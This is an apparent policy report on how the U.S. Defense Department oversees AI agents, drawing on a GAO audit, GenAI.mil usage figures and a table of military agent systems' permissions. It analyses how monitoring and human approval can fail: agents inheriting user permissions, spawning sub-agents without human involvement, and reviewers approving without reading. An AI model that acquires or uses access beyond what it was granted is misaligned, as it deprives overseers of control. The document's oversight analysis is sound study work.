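GAO examined that oversight in *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, published on October 14, 2026. "Responsible AI" is the department's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, partly so that people will adopt them faster. The effort is based on five ethical principles from 2020 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work. CDAO issues guidance and oversees the effort, while the military services and agencies carry out most of it.

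CDAO's Responsible AI Division has had little capacity to do its part. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including one for an ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarizes the audit. Only three were filled, a figure that Oliverio also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring.

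The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four organizations told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning about other organizations' practices while building its own oversight. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets. In April 2026, four years after the plan came out, 29 of its 64 lines of work were unfinished.

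GAO also surveyed ten organizations, including U.S. Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Finding about the selected project | Organizations, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
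| Expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether there would be such monitoring | 3 |
| Had not identified operational risks | 4 |
| Had no requirements matching the department's responsible-AI tenets | 4 |

Almost all of them had a body to oversee the project, but fewer had done the work such a body would need. The monitoring result is probably the most worrying for agents, because an office that doesn't monitor an agent won't find out when the agent's test results are no longer accurate. Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that vendors would not reveal enough about their models.

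These results are weak evidence about the whole department. GAO cautioned that the ten cases can't represent the rest, and the survey closed in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened. The audit also doesn't show that any particular system was unsafe. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) concludes only that projects don't always follow the guidelines closely.

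GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email but set no completion date. Its agreement on staffing seems to conflict with the officials' prediction that the posts would stay empty.

The department had also redefined responsible AI, which in Hegseth's January strategy includes using models without vendor restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Since August 2025, CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The under secretary, Emil Michael, is one of the main advocates of rapid adoption. CDAO now has to get AI into use quickly and also judge whether it is ready, and it has far more people working on the first job. The arrangement could still work if good testing speeds adoption, as the department argues.

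### Keeping track of half a million agents

The department can't easily oversee agents it hasn't counted. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, and they thought the real number was higher. A use case is a scenario in which someone uses AI, so all of GenAI.mil, with its half a million agents, might count as one or a few. A list of use cases can't show how many of those agents are still running, who is responsible for them, or whether any can change a record.

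This is the background to the defense intelligence security official's warning that governing every agent will be "nearly impossible". In the same Defense One article, the official also welcomed the "many opportunities" to let people build their own agents.

Other officials sound much more reassuring, citing the security authorization for GenAI.mil, CDAO's test team and commanders who make every targeting decision. Army Cyber Command has a governance board for its own agents, and the Army wants IRON to have confidence thresholds and a kill switch. Both groups of officials can be right, because most of these safeguards apply to one platform or program and none records what every agent in the department is doing.

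How serious this is depends on what governing an agent requires. Spending half an hour reviewing each of 500,000 agents would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. CDAO's Responsible AI Division has three people and couldn't do it, and many of the agents would have changed before the reviewers finished.

Most of the half a million GenAI.mil agents probably don't need an individual review. If administrators give them no way to write to other systems, one well-tested permission check limits them all. Reviewers could then concentrate on the exceptions. If 1 percent of the agents had permission to change records, and each took four hours to review, the job would need about ten people for a year, which is more than the division has but not impossible.

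The approach works only if the department knows which agents are the exceptions. The department would need a register of each agent's owner, model, tools and permissions, and software that blocks any agent not listed. Without a register, colleagues may go on using an agent that a departed employee built and shared, even though nobody still there knows the reasons for its instructions.

Permission checks are also less effective for agents that only read data, because queries by different agents could each be harmless but together reveal a secret. To catch this, the department would have to look for patterns across many agents' logs, which would probably require more AI.

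## Whether tools turn advice into operational access, and how fast

So far, most military agents only advise. They read data, write drafts or flag suspicious activity, and a person decides what to do. The number of people using AI at the Pentagon has grown about twentyfold since December 2025, but there is little public sign that agents' permissions have grown with it. The main exceptions are new Army cyber programs that call for agents to act by themselves from the start. Limited money and computing power hold those programs back somewhat. The networks themselves may be a bigger obstacle, because the general in charge of defending them considers them too complicated to automate safely.

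### The cases side by side

Few of the organizations involved have published their agents' permissions, so several entries in this table are inferences.

| System | Network | Reads | Changes | Who approves | Can people undo it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil agents | Unclassified | Uploaded files, policy documents, probably some live data | Apparently nothing outside the platform | The user, who reviews each draft | Yes, until someone submits the draft | In use |
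| Thunderforge | Not public | Planning data | Draft plans and simulations | Staff and commander | Yes, until units act on the plan | Reportedly in use |
| Maven Smart System | Classified | Sensor data and intelligence | Passes on strike orders | Whoever orders the strike | Not after a strike | In use |
| Task Force Lexington's hunting agents | The Army's part of the DODIN | Logs and files | Apparently nothing | People, for any response | Nothing to undo | In use |
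| Agent Network | Not public | Intelligence and operational systems | Which targets commanders see | A commander, for each strike | Options yes, strikes no | Planned; first agents in development |
| IRON | Army networks | Security alerts | Would isolate computers, block traffic and install patches | Software, within thresholds that administrators set | The command, but not the disruption | Pilot under contract |
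| Digital Targeting Web (UK) | British and allied | Sensor data | Would redirect drones and share data | People for targets, apparently nobody for drone moves | A drone's route, but not shared data | Planned |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Foreign networks | Whatever it finds there | Would disable or delete systems | People beforehand, perhaps nobody at the time | Often not | Planned |

Every system the table marks as in use either changes nothing outside a document or simulation, or waits for a person before doing so. The last three systems would have operational access, but there is no public report of any of them acting on a live network. Biddle calls ECHOTRIBBLE "nascent".

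Two smaller cases could be exceptions to this pattern. Maven's disclosure feature may release intelligence to allies without a person approving each item, and Task Force Lexington's red team agents may alter the systems they attack. Neither Palantir nor the Army has published enough to determine whether they do.

### How an adviser could gain access

A search tool doesn't give an agent operational access, however capable the model is. The worry is that an agent will gain that access gradually, without anyone deciding to create an autonomous system.

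An agent could gain operational access by inheriting a user's permissions. Say a supply sergeant builds an agent to summarize stock levels in four warehouses. The sergeant's account can also order transfers between them, but the agent can't do this while it has only a search tool. A year later, an administrator adds a tool that submits transfer orders. If the agent works through the sergeant's account, it may now be able to move stock with permissions the Army gave the sergeant, even though nobody considered whether the agent should have them.

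When CISA (2026) announced the allied guidance on agents, it listed among the new risks "privilege escalation", in which a program or person gains more access than intended. TechInformed notes that some agents can also create sub-agents, which work without continuous human involvement. The sergeant's agent might hand the transfers to a sub-agent the sergeant doesn't know exists.

A required approval could stop the transfer, but approvals tend to become routine when there are many of them. Breaking Defense put the traffic on GenAI.mil at about 180,000 agent sessions a week in April. If someone spent five minutes checking the result of each session, the total would be:

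180,000 × 5 minutes = 900,000 minutes = 15,000 hours a week

That is a week's work for 375 reviewers working 40 hours each. If the number of sessions has since grown as fast as the number of agents, the work would now take more than 1,800 reviewers, but the department has not published a newer weekly count.

Users check their own drafts, so the total review time, divided among GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users in April, would have averaged less than a minute per person per week. The burden is much greater for heavy users. Someone who runs 40 sessions a week would need more than three hours to check the drafts properly, or 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. If one draft in 50 contains a serious mistake, this person would have no serious mistakes to find in nearly half of all weeks, and the quick check would seem to work just as well. The habit of checking quickly would result in some bad documents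 on GenAI.mil, but with an agent that acts after approval, it would let bad actions through.

Some evidence suggests that people hand over approvals when software lets them. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, summarized by The Decoder, new users had the agent's actions approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Some of that trust is probably deserved, since experienced users know what the agent does well and the product has improved. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of their code. An officer who approves fuel deliveries has less chance to reverse a mistake but is about as tempted to approve requests without reading them.

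Managers can add to the volume of AI output. One anonymous official told Vincent about ordering their own team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wants people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but an order like that produces more output without giving anyone more time to check it.

Commanders may also loosen limits on purpose. Lt. Gen. Eubank already plans to, and the Army has considered a "risk continuum" policy that could allow more autonomy in wartime, according to Breaking Defense. Wayne Sok said in August that the Army responds to threats "at the human speed" but needs to respond "at the machine speed", DefenseScoop reported. By that standard, a two-minute wait for approval is too slow. Neither Eubank nor Sok seems to have said publicly what would make the Army tighten the limits again, such as a near miss or a change of model.

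### Why access may not follow

Permission is separate from ability. A model that could plan a whole campaign can't change one fuel order from a read-only account. Some of the best evidence that the department has kept the two separate comes from an official who complained that GenAI.mil can do too little. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil has no API (a connection that lets other programs use it), can't work inside an inbox and, the official said, doesn't let the official build agents. Colleagues had built hundreds of thousands of agents by then, so the official may have meant agents that work across other programs.

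To keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it is able to do, the department has to control permissions consistently, and its tools for that are unfinished. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reports that in November DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity and access system. DISA calls such a system the "critical first layer" of zero trust, a design in which the network checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside. Individual systems already check permissions, but administrators have to set the same rule correctly in many places, and one wrong setting may be enough to give an agent access it should not have.

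The department's deadline for reaching its "target level" of zero trust is the end of fiscal 2027, in September, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026). That is about 11 months after the Army announced its contractors for IRON. The Army wants IRON itself to follow a zero-trust model, so the pilot doesn't have to wait for the rest of the department. The greater risk is probably to older systems that an agent can reach before they meet the new standard.

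Most agents only write drafts, and half a million agents with no permission to change anything have no more operational access than one such agent. A draft can still influence a decision by what it leaves out, as Davidovic argues about targeting. This influence is separate from operational access, and removing write permission would not reduce it.

Divided networks help too, because an agent on an unclassified network can't directly reach SIPRNet. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads DISA and the command that defends the department's networks, wants further barriers within SIPRNet. Under the design he described in November, a corps commander could accept a risk inside the corps's own part of the network, but any data leaving that part would pass through a security checkpoint. An agent's mistake in one corps would be less likely to spread to another.

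But the software on those networks is becoming less divided. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. The Air Force's Cloud One holds applications for command and control, logistics and personnel data in one system. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) reports that it has been breached. Combining functions this way makes an account with too many permissions more dangerous, because an agent using it could go from personnel files to supply orders without crossing between networks.

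An agent with access to one system doesn't thereby gain command of forces. An agent that can reroute fuel trucks can't order a brigade to attack, and officers would probably question an attack order that no commander remembered giving. This answers the more dramatic fears well, but a minor technical permission can still matter a great deal in a fight. In *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), Stanton gives the example of an infantryman under fire whose radio depends on the network. If an agent changed a setting elsewhere, the radio could go dead, even though the agent had no authority over the infantryman and no connection to a weapon.

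### Gradual drift and deliberate design

The table mostly supports the replies for systems already in use. If agents were gradually gaining access through inherited permissions and tired reviewers, GenAI.mil would be the most likely place to see it, since it has by far the most agents. But almost nine months after Agent Designer opened, there is no public case of a GenAI.mil agent changing a military record by itself.

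For the planned systems, officials instead wrote access into the requirements. The Army asked for software that cuts off computers and software that neutralizes targets before it had chosen anyone to build either. Britain did much the same with its drones. The Army's hunting agents are the clearest case in which officials plan to loosen limits gradually, though a board is supposed to approve each step.

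The difference affects what kind of oversight would help. Auditors checking accounts might catch the supply sergeant's agent, but they would learn nothing new about IRON, whose access is intentional. Overseers need to scrutinize which commands IRON may send and how sure it must be before sending them. For the hunting agents, they need to scrutinize each decision by the board, including how much evidence the board asked for.

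Gradual drift is also harder for outsiders to see. The Army had to publish a notice to find companies for IRON, but an administrator can switch on a new GenAI.mil connection without telling the public. The lack of known cases on GenAI.mil is therefore only mildly reassuring. A count of the platform's write connections, even without details, would be much better evidence than a count of its users.

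### Four measures of pace

The number of users is the easiest measure to find. This table sets it beside announced changes in what GenAI.mil's agents can do.

| Date | People using the platform | New powers for its agents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 already using other AI tools | None; the platform opens with chat only |
| Early February 2026 | Over 1 million | None announced |
| March | No figure | Users can build agents that read and draft |
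| April | About 1.3 million | None announced |
| June | 1.5–1.6 million | Search of defense policy documents |
| August | No figure | Queries to live data, according to one official briefing |
| September | 1.7 million, or over 2 million | None announced |

The February figure comes from DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, and the June figures come from CDAO and from Emil Michael, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). Harper gives the lower number for September, and Graham gives the higher one.

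The Pentagon's AI platform gained its first million users in about two months. By the lower September figure, it took more than seven months to gain the next 700,000. Growth would be expected to slow once a large share of the three-million-person workforce had logged in. The figures also mix regular and occasional use. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", and Constantin (2026) also called them daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In September, James Mazol put the number of people using it nearly every day at about half a million. Use may have fallen, but Michael was probably describing everyone who had tried the platform.

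All the new powers in the table involve reading or drafting, and none lets an agent change anything in another system. The number of users therefore grew twentyfold with no announced increase in operational access. The department doesn't publish the most useful figure, which is the number of agent accounts that can change a live system without a person's approval. For the systems compared here, the public record suggests that this number is near zero, though Maven's disclosure feature and the red team agents may be exceptions. Secret programs could make the true number higher.

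Budgets are a poor guide to how much operational access an agent has. U.S. Cyber Command's request for AI rose from $5 million to $138 million in a year, though these figures are requests, not spending. The department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, almost 900 times the value of the $2.6 million Project Griffin pilot. The difference reflects the size of the projects more than their autonomy, because most of Maven's cost presumably goes to data, software and support for its 100,000 users. An agent that can disconnect Army computers need not be expensive, and a $2.6 million pilot could grant more operational access than all of GenAI.mil.

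**Time from announcement to use.** The Army and the department can now start programs quickly, but they have finished only those with limited permissions.

| Program | Starting point | Latest public milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | June 16: OpenAI promises it for "early July" | August 31: available | 11 weeks |
| Task Force Lexington | April: the Army sets it up | August: agents search the network daily | About 4 months |
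| ECHOTRIBBLE | June 24: event for vendors | October: managers pick one bid | About 4 months |
| Agent Network | January 9: named in the strategy | June 25: launch, with first targeting agents due within a year | 5½ months to launch, up to 17 to use |
| Project Griffin | April 27: tabletop exercise | October: the Army announces contractors | 6 months |

ChatGPT is a helpful comparison because it was a finished product that millions of people already used. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, reported the planned release date, which the Pentagon missed by about eight weeks. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the release followed months of security testing. An agent that can disconnect a server would presumably take longer to release than a drafting tool for unclassified work.

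Project Griffin has moved quickly so far. In August, Brandon Pugh, the Army's cyber advisor, said he didn't want the call for proposals to stay open for months and that the Army "may or may not" run a pilot, according to AFCEA. By late October, the Army had two contractors for a pilot. When he announced them, Pugh also spoke of adopting agents for "network defense and disruption", Harper reported. That phrase echoes the White House cyber strategy and is broader than the defensive job the Army has described for IRON. Progress may slow when the contractors have to show that the system can distinguish an attack from an administrator's routine maintenance.

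### What slows it down

The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wants it to choose models of the right size for each job instead of putting AI into everything. A small model can sort leave requests, and using a large one takes computing capacity away from someone with a harder problem. Limited computing capacity restricts how much people use agents much more than it restricts what the agents may do, because a request to delete a record takes about as much computing as a request to read it.

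**Token costs** probably slow the agents with the most access more than they slow the rest. If a GenAI.mil session uses 200,000 tokens at a dollar per million, the 180,000 weekly sessions would cost $36,000 a week, or about $1.9 million a year. That is a small sum for the Pentagon, and a five-minute review of each session by someone paid $50 an hour would cost about 20 times as much. An agent like IRON has to read alerts day and night, so it could cost several times more than all the office drafting on GenAI.mil. Token costs may slow such agents less each year, since prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly.

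U.S. Cyber Command's switchable systems should make the next forced change of supplier faster than the replacement of Claude, but the military would still have to retest its agents after each change. If the Army's board wanted six weeks of supervised work before letting an agent act alone, an agent whose model changed every two months would spend about 70 percent of its time under supervision, and one whose model changed every month would never act alone.

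The board could test faster, accept older evidence or keep one model for longer. Keeping one model seems best for an agent with operational access, though it conflicts with Hegseth's push for the newest models. Drafting agents can change models more freely because a person still has to use the draft.

The Pentagon is short 24,000 cyber workers in a workforce of about 240,000, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon is making AI a required part of cyber workers' training, and it plans to hire people based on how they perform the job's tasks, with AI allowed, rather than on their credentials. That should help, though a course on using AI doesn't necessarily teach someone to notice when an agent has misread a network.

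The shortage also pushes commanders toward agents. Eubank called creating them the "fastest, easiest, smartest, best way" to add to his workforce, DefenseScoop reported. But Stanton said in September that he won't let people unleash an agent on a network he is responsible for unless they know what it is doing, and that they first need to understand coding, ports and protocols. Units with many vacancies have the most to gain from agents but the fewest people who could meet that condition. Stanton's view could have a lot of influence outside the Army, because Task Force Lexington is already sharing its tools with his command.

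The condition of military networks may be the hardest limit on operational access. Stanton says the military has put off maintaining them for three decades. This makes automated defense more necessary, since attackers with AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious break-in, and he says the number of previously unknown flaws has grown tenfold. It also makes automated defense more dangerous, because nobody can be sure what else depends on an old system. In November he said the department must automate changes to its networks to keep up with attackers, but can't do so until it simplifies them.

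Standard equipment can make automated changes less risky. Suppose the department's sites use 40 different network designs, and an automated change has a 1 percent chance of breaking something unexpected in each. The chance of at least one failure is about 33 percent. With four standard designs and the same risk in each, the chance falls to about 4 percent, and engineers would have far fewer designs to test beforehand.

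Stanton has suggested that people test changes on a digital twin, a software copy of a network, before an agent makes them on the real one. A twin would help most where a mistake could cut off troops, but it has to match the real network closely. If it leaves out an old server that carries a unit's radio traffic, a change that disables the radios could pass the test. To build an accurate twin, the department would first have to inventory its networks, and for the older ones that may take longer than building the agent.
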